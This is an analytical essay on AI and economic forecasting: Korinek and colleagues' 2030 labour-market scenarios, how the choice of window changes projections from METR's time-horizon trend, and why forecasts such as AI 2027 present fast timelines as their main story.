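Only the starting points for m and d rest on measurements from around 2026. For m, Korinek and colleagues use 0.14, from a study of which occupational tasks people already do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They call this conservative, because the study counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks for which people seldom use Claude. For d, they start from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. They lower this to 0.10, based on their own judgement, because firms that use AI do so for only some tasks and some of the time.

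Other values come from published research:

- The starting gain per task, between 0.30 and 0.45, reflects field trials and studies of firms at the frontier, including one of work at Anthropic. An analysis of conversations with Claude suggested a gain of 1.6, or nearly fivefold productivity, and the scenarios start at about a quarter of that.
- The 2030 values of m span the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of published ratings of which tasks language models could do.
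- About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, and about three quarters of the use through its programming interface. These figures match the modest and substantial automation shares.
- Over 1987–2017, the American economy created about one new task for every two that it automated, which gives the modest value of ρ. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace.
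- The modest search discount of 0.17 comes from American data on how often unemployed people change occupations. Managers and professionals do so less often, which would suggest about 0.09 for them.

The other inputs are assumptions, including diffusion in 2030, the final gain per task, and the extreme values for automation, new tasks and job search. How fast employers post jobs is also assumed in every scenario, and it partly offsets the other assumptions. Employers outside the cognitive occupations post jobs five times as fast in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, which keeps unemployment lower than it would otherwise be.

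The measured starting points therefore do little to determine the results. With the mid-2026 values, m × d × a is between 0.004 and 0.006. By 2030 this product has to grow about threefold in the modest scenario, elevenfold in the substantial one and 38-fold in the extreme one. The user supplies these increases, so nothing in the model explains them.

Even labour's starting share is open to question. Korinek and colleagues use 60%, which they call the conventional American value. Brown (2026) reports in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that workers' share hit a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, presumably on a different measure.

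### Which estimates the scenarios match

Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with earlier work. The GDP gain in the modest scenario is slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and of the same order as figures from the OECD. The substantial scenario corresponds to forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. Goldman Sachs, for instance, expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The extreme scenario goes far beyond these forecasts, so Korinek and colleagues compare it with models in which AGI causes growth to accelerate sharply, and with *AI 2027*.

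These comparisons show that the three scenarios cover most of the published range. They support the individual numbers less strongly, partly because Korinek co-wrote one of the 2023 estimates and two of the works on AGI-driven growth are also his. The middle scenario's growth rate of 5.4% is also well above the 3.5% that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast even if AI progress is rapid, so it is not a consensus view.

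### An earlier model with a date for AGI

Korinek's earlier scenarios started instead from the question of when machines would be able to do everything people can. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, described three possibilities: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. The timeframes came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%, whereas the 2026 paper gives no probabilities. The 10% minimum is not very informative, because any one of three mutually exclusive scenarios could still have a probability of nearly 80%.

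Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, set out the full model and added a fourth scenario. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for each task. In their model, the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually reach it and can do every task; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

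In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise indefinitely. In their "baseline AGI scenario", full automation takes 20 years and growth eventually reaches 18% a year. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If AGI arrives in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

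Small changes in the model's structure could reverse these results. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, with a 10% share of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years instead of rising forever.

The 2026 model is more useful than the 2024 simulations for a government planning the next few years, because Korinek and colleagues added slow adoption and unemployment. The 2024 simulations assumed that firms used a technology as soon as it was available and that displaced workers found work at once at whatever wage the market offered. However, the 2026 scenarios stop in 2030, before machines can do all cognitive work, so they don't test the earlier finding that wages collapse under full automation.

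### Running the public's answers through the model

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about five of the seven inputs, leaving out the new-task ratio and the posting speed. For the share of tasks, respondents said when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030. Korinek and colleagues converted this into a share of all work by assuming that all eight tasks together stand for 95% of cognitive work, which is itself 62% of the total:

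m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The other median answers gave values of 0.40 for diffusion, 0.44 for the gain per task, 0.47 for the automation share and 0.064 for the search discount, which corresponds to about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. The public thus expects very capable AI, but also limited use and much less automation than in the substantial scenario.

For the main results, Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, then took the median of the outcomes. The paper's introduction instead describes the median answers as the inputs to the simulation. The median outcomes were GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, both close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3% to 19%. Anthropic's web page gives the typical result as a GDP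 gain of 10% and unemployment of around 5%. The equation for output uses every surveyed input except the search discount. With the median answers, it gives a gain of about 11% before any loss from unemployment, so the web page's GDP figure may come from a single run of the model with those answers.

The match with the substantial scenario is less informative than it looks, because Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, including new tasks and the supply of capital. This pulls the results towards the scenario. They also applied answers about time savings from today's AI to 2030.

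The wording of the capability question may matter even more. When the survey asked people in cognitive occupations what share of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030, the median answer was 27%, whereas the list of eight tasks implied 71%. Using 27% would give an m of about 0.17, below even the modest scenario's value.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason their scenarios stop at 2030. More capable robots would raise output further, but they would also compete with the workers who gain most in the extreme scenario. Wages in other occupations rise by a third in that scenario because physical work still needs people. If robotics advances quickly, the model probably overstates those wages and understates unemployment, because displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to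 move into.

The model also lacks the usual feedback from layoffs to spending. Unemployed people buy less, which can put others out of work, so the more disruptive scenarios probably have too little unemployment and too much output. The model also omits the construction of data centres, which works in the other direction by adding to demand. Finally, it doesn't allow for lasting losses of pay. It assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the full wage there, whereas studies of past layoffs found losses of 10 to 20% among those who found new work.

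AI has a very small effect on research in the model. A larger economy spends more on research, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. By 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% above its no-AI level. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since better research in their model doesn't lead to further automation or better AI. This omission limits growth less than it might seem, because the value the authors choose for a includes the gains from AI that improves itself, which Anthropic expects the extreme scenario would require. Since the model takes these gains as given, it can show their effects but can't help judge whether they will occur.

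Eighteen economists commented on a draft. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, which challenges all three scenarios because cognitive employment falls in each. Anthropic has left these criticisms open for later versions and notes that it did not ask the reviewers to endorse its conclusions.

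Anthropic, the publisher, has an interest in the subject because it sells the technology whose effects its economists are estimating and plans to use the model to inform its policy proposals. It also supplied the usage data behind the starting value of m and the lower automation shares. The equations are public and users can replace any of the main inputs, so outsiders can check how the results follow from the assumptions. They can check less about the 2030 values, which the authors had the most freedom to choose and which affect the results most.

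## What serves as the baseline, and how fast is the current trend?

Korinek and colleagues had to choose how much AI would be able to do in 2030. Many scenario writers instead extend a trend, assuming that AI will keep improving at its past rate. This spares them from predicting a breakthrough or a slowdown, but they still have to choose which period to measure, because AI has improved at different rates in different periods. For METR's time horizons, defensible choices give values for 2030 that differ by a factor of more than 400.

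### How METR fits the trend

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success, which in simplified form is

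P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives a probability of one half when t = h.

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + T/D

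T is the release date in days, a is a constant and D is the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

The straight line, which represents exponential growth, is an assumption. METR defends it on the grounds that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

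### The choice of window

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting dates, on both its old task set and a larger new one. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| Models released | Old tasks (170) | New tasks (228) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

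The trend is faster when measured from a later starting date, and it also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's new tasks, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes made the trend since 2023 faster. The trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

Most later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives a fitted doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) had put it at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024.

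A long window includes more models, so a single unusually high or low measurement affects the trend less. But it gives weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were built and trained very differently from today's systems. A short window reflects current methods, but it has few data points, and the latest are the least certain.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to be wary of the windows that start in 2023 or 2024. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between March 2023, when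 GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be due more to measuring difficulty in human time than to improvement in the models.

Growth since then has been on the harder stretch and still seems to have been fast. The horizon went from about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two doublings in six months. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth from GPT-5 to the bottom of that interval would mean a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the old trend, while growth to the top would mean about six weeks. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

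### What each rate gives for 2030

The start of 2030 is about 1,420 days after mid-February 2026. If the horizon was 12 hours in mid-February 2026 and doubles every 196 days, it will double 1,420/196 ≈ 7.2 times by the start of 2030, reaching about 1,800 hours. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon at the start of 2030 | Working years | Horizon reaches one working year |
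|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 7.2 | 1,800 hours | 0.9 | Early 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 10.8 | 22,000 hours | 11 | October 2028 |
| 122 days (four months) | 11.6 | 38,000 hours | 19 | August 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 16.0 | 760,000 hours | 380 | December 2027 |

Small differences in doubling time compound, so they greatly change what a scenario projects for a fixed date, but they have much less effect on when AI reaches a fixed level. All four rates reach a one-year horizon within about 26 months of one another. People who seem to disagree widely about 2030 may therefore differ by only about two years on when a given capability will arrive.

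The starting point matters less than the slope. At the slowest rate, starting from 5.3 or 66 hours instead of 12 gives about 800 or 10,000 hours in 2030, a twelvefold range, while the choice of window gives a range of more than 400-fold. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same pattern when he allowed for errors in the human completion times. Plausible systematic errors moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the errors grew with task length, for example because METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, but he did not have the data to test that.

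### Beyond 16 hours

None of the values in the table is close to anything METR has measured. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, it had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. It had timed people on 5 of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

It is also somewhat unclear what the larger numbers would mean. METR counts only work that nobody can easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. People hardly ever do a single 38,000-hour task, because an organisation would divide a project that size among many employees. No human task corresponds to a horizon of several hundred working years, so such a figure is best read as a sign that the extrapolation has gone beyond the range where the measure makes sense.

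*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new tasks that METR released in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating from coding tasks doesn't cover this kind of work, which includes much of what a researcher does.

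### One label, different speeds

For the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues chose a doubling time of seven months, at the slow end of the table, to reach 24 days (584 hours) by mid-2030. Their starting value of 137 minutes matches METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time (2 hours and 17 minutes). Elsewhere they give 217 minutes for GPT-5, which is probably a slip in converting that figure. METR's revised estimate of 214 minutes is close to 217, but METR published it only in January 2026, after the cutoff for Hobbs and colleagues' evidence.

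The 24 days are for a 50% success rate. At 80% success, eight doublings from GPT-5's 26 minutes give about 111 hours, or slightly less than three working weeks. This figure is more useful to an employer who can't accept failure half the time.

The Government Office for Science reports a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, which agrees with METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. From there, even a seven-month doubling time would bring the horizon to the OECD's 584 hours in about May 2029, a year early, and a four-month doubling time would do so around the end of 2027. Someone who thinks the current doubling time is four months would call the faster path a continuation of the trend, but the OECD's definition would class it as an acceleration. Two ministries could therefore both plan for "continued progress" and expect quite different technologies.

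### The trend that economists extend

Official growth forecasts also start from the past, but they extend the growth of output rather than AI. Forecasters typically project the number of workers, the amount of capital and a trend in productivity, then add up their contributions to growth. The American baselines that Karger and colleagues collected are around 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. At 2.0%, GDP takes about 35 years to double.

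The economists have a good reason for their choice of window. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century, during which electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread through the economy. Anyone who forecast a lasting jump in growth from one of them would have been wrong. On this view, past growth already includes the effects of important technologies arriving at the usual rate, and AI is the next one.

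Since 2019, AI time horizons have grown from seconds to hours while GDP has kept growing at its usual pace, so it is coherent to expect both trends to continue. But this requires the link between them to stay weak, and the past is a poor guide to whether it will. AI systems that can only handle 30-second tasks have little effect on output, however fast their time horizons are growing, and the economy has never had systems that could do weeks of work unaided.

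Korinek and colleagues use the same 2% for their economy without AI. They and the official forecasters can both be right only if AI accounts for almost none of the official figure.

### How well the rule has worked

The main advantage of trend continuation is its explicit rule. Anyone can repeat the calculation and test it against later results, and a critic has to name what will change and when. For example, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours. Extending that to February 2026 gives a little over 5 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 11 hours with a four-month one. METR's estimate was 12 hours, so the four-month forecast was closer, although the seven-month forecast was right at the edge of METR's interval.

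Forecasters who started from the long trend have tended to guess too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast, made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

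Expecting a sudden jump above the trend did not work well either. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 because of a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that are scored automatically. GPT-5's horizon was between two and four hours, depending on the set of tasks. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any large jump. The rule held up reasonably well over one year, though the choice of window already mattered within that year.

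### Inputs that can't grow forever

A trend continues only if its causes do. The estimates that Hobbs and colleagues reviewed suggest that electricity supply may begin to limit the growth of training compute around 2030. If it does, a baseline that ends in 2030 may narrowly avoid the limit, but one that runs to 2035 can't.

The faster growth since 2024 may depend on causes that will run out sooner. Developers have moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which works especially well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, developers can no longer expand it much faster than their overall computing budget. If this one-time shift accounts for part of the growth since 2024, the rate since 2019 would be a better guide to the late 2020s. So far the measurements don't show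 the slowdown that this explanation implies.

### Clean tests and messy work

Critics also doubt that the measured trend describes the work people care about. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes or require cooperation, and that its sample of human testers is small and biased. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that success half the time is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI. METR concedes much of this, describing its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and comparing its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

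Ramez Naam tries to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that AI systems doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

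A constant gap, even a large one, would only delay the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. The more serious part of Naam's argument is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more mixed evidence. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. At those success rates, the length of task that AI can handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the OECD assumes.

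AI may therefore be improving quickly at sometimes finishing long tasks, and more slowly at reliably finishing shorter ones. METR's tests don't show this difference, since its time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates. A scenario writer interested in AI research, where someone can discard failed attempts, has reason to extend the 50% trend. For hospitals or tax offices, the slower growth in reliability is probably the better baseline.

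### Slow diffusion as the default

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different baseline. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed economies profoundly but over decades. They argue that after AI methods improve, companies still have to turn them into dependable products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around them. These later stages depend on how quickly people and institutions can change, so faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed them up.

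Unlike the low scenarios in the British and OECD sets, this baseline does not require AI progress to slow down. In the British set, AI spreads that slowly only in "Slow Burn", where progress in capability has also slowed, so a department that finds Narayanan and Kapoor convincing would have to write its own scenario.

The model by Korinek and colleagues can represent this view. If the extreme scenario had the modest scenario's slower diffusion (0.20 instead of 0.60) and kept its other inputs, its GDP gain for 2030 would fall from 32% to roughly 12%, which is still larger than in the substantial scenario. This estimate uses the paper's approximate equation and assumes that the effect of more expensive capital shrinks in proportion.

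One reply is that the comparison with electricity makes AI's spread look too slow. Firms had to buy motors and rebuild factories to use electricity, whereas they can use AI on computers they already own. Even so, most American firms weren't using AI in late 2025, according to the Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite.

A stronger reply is that the companies building AI don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI in October 2026 was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, capabilities could grow very quickly while hospitals and ministries are still running pilot projects. Slow diffusion would then be a sensible baseline for scenarios about the economy, but it would be misleading in scenarios about capability or security.

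The strength of this reply depends on how much of the research AI can do. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The company says that people remain central to the work. The useless tests that models designed for METR are further evidence of AI's limits, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

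### When acceleration becomes the baseline

In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach this conclusion, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly.

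At least part of the speed-up has other explanations. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which a company can do only once. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

If the acceleration is real, writers who "continue the trend" might assume either that progress continues at the new, doubled rate or that the rate itself keeps rising because better AI speeds up research further. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The qualifier matters because a rising growth rate is even harder to extrapolate than a constant one.

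In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi takes the new evidence seriously and gives superintelligence in 2027 a substantial chance. He puts the probability that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by then at somewhat under 50%. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline scenario rather than as one possibility. He thinks an adequate plan must work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.

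## Why do some forecasts tell a fast case as their main story?

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known account of superintelligence arriving in 2027, but when it came out, none of its authors thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by then. Some of their reasons for telling a fast story anyway were practical. Others come from the way forecasters summarise uncertain dates, so those reasons affect other forecasts too.

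### How *AI 2027* got its date

*AI 2027* began with a draft in early 2024, when lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland explains the reasoning in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long projects, in which it has to plan, notice mistakes and change its approach. Developers had done little training on such projects, so he thought a few tenfold increases in that training might be enough for AI to handle them. He also knew of no benchmark that AI would fail to master by about 2027 if trends continued.

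In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. The main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark results and real work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, explained at the launch why the story stayed in 2027. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year, and that "it would be annoying to change". Lifland gives the second reason too, saying that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but that moving the main events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story.

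The co-authors expected slower progress. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, and Alexander wrote that the other members, himself included, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. The midpoint between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's would have been 2029 or 2030.

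In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the story their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. "Best guess" can mean either the most likely year or the median, the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving. A reader who assumed the median would have expected AGI too early.

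### Why the most likely year comes before the median

AGI can't arrive before today, but it could take many decades. In most forecasts, the probability of it arriving in a given year therefore tends to rise quickly to a peak and then fall slowly. Lifland adds that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in the 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, each further step will take longer.

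Statisticians often represent such a waiting time with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This shape arises when many uncertain factors multiply one another. If m is the median waiting time and σ measures the uncertainty, then

mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose that m is four years, counted from the start of 2025, and σ is 0.8. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from anyone's forecast. They give:

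- a mode of 2.1 years, in early 2027
- a median of 4 years, at the start of 2029
- a mean of 5.5 years, in mid-2030.

Only 21% of the probability lies before the mode, so a forecaster with these beliefs could call early 2027 the most likely date for AGI and also say that it will probably take longer. Alexander described *AI 2027* in similar terms.

The most likely year is also only slightly more likely than the years around it. In the example, 2027 has a probability of 17%, compared with 15% for 2026 and 14% for 2028. There is a 64% chance that AGI arrives after 2027. A small change in σ could move the mode to another year without moving the median.

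Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AI able to replace human programmers would exist by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070. The skew also affects how forecasters respond to evidence. The AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence for early arrival would probably make its members more certain of the date, while evidence for late arrival might make them less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

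Forecasters can also share a mode, or most likely year, and still have different medians. When Lifland recorded his interview, before the group's August forecasts, he and Kokotajlo both put the most likely year for AGI at around 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, while Lifland's was about 2035.

Writing a story event by event can make its timeline even faster. Imagine a project with ten steps, each of which has a 20% chance of a six-month delay. The average total delay is a year. But each step will probably finish on time, so a writer who always picks the most likely next event will describe a project with no delays, which has only an 11% chance of happening.

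### Median inputs and default settings

Forecasters who use a computer model can produce another kind of central case by setting every input to its median and running the model once. The result is easy to explain because it's a single trajectory with definite dates. However, the AI Futures Project warns that it can differ significantly from the median result of thousands of runs with randomly chosen inputs.

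Suppose AGI requires two steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each step is two years, so the run with median inputs takes four years. The nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the true median is seven. The single run is three years too early because it leaves out the chance that at least one step takes six years.

Lifland's forecasts have the same property. In the interview, his median date was about 2032 for automated coding and about 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Adding 1.25 years to the first date would put AGI in about 2033, nearly two years before his median date for it.

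The error can also go the other way. If three companies work independently and each has an even chance of building AGI by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The run with median inputs would still have the first AGI arrive in 2030, although the median date for the first success would be earlier.

A public forecasting tool also has to show someone's inputs by default. The AI Futures Project's online model originally opened with Lifland's inputs, and several journalists mistook the resulting dates for Kokotajlo's. In January 2026 the group made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, because he is better known and visitors were likely to assume the forecast was his. His overall median for AGI was then the end of 2030, about four years earlier than Lifland's, which was the start of 2035. Visitors who don't change the inputs therefore now see a faster forecast than before.

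### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasting model published with *AI 2027* extended METR's time horizons until AI could replace human programmers. Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster version, each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one. He argues that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because AI will beat the best people at tasks of any length. He also thinks someone who can do a 100-year task already has nearly all the skills for a 500-year task, while going from a one-minute task to a five-minute task requires many new ones.

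This is a plausible reason for the curve to steepen, but it doesn't determine when. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is

D + rD + r²D + … = D / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times D, and with r = 0.95, after twenty times D. If the first doubling takes five months, that is 50 months in one case and 100 in the other. But after six doublings, a 64-fold increase, the two curves are only about three months apart. Past measurements therefore hardly help to choose between dates that differ by more than four years. The formula also doesn't include the present time horizon.

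Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on which trend to extend and how.

The pseudonymous critic titotal published a detailed critique of the model, which Lifland says made some good points and led the team to change the model, though he considers it too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already helped him find several problems. One error made progress in the model much too fast, because the model assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would also double the rate of progress, even though improvements get harder to find over time.

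These criticisms weaken the model as evidence for 2027, but they don't explain why the authors chose that year. Kokotajlo had settled on it before the model existed, and Lifland describes the published timing forecasts mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning.

### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions since publication. It uses several milestones:

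- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- AGI, in these forecasts, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
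|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

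In 2025 Lifland moved his dates later, mainly because he corrected the old model and then built a new one. In April 2026 he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon at 80% success that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

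In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. They assume that the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

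The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, 1.04, would give spring 2030, while 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would give September 2027. His own median was November 2027 because the full model includes AI's growing effect on research. He was somewhat more confident because extending the trends in uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views.

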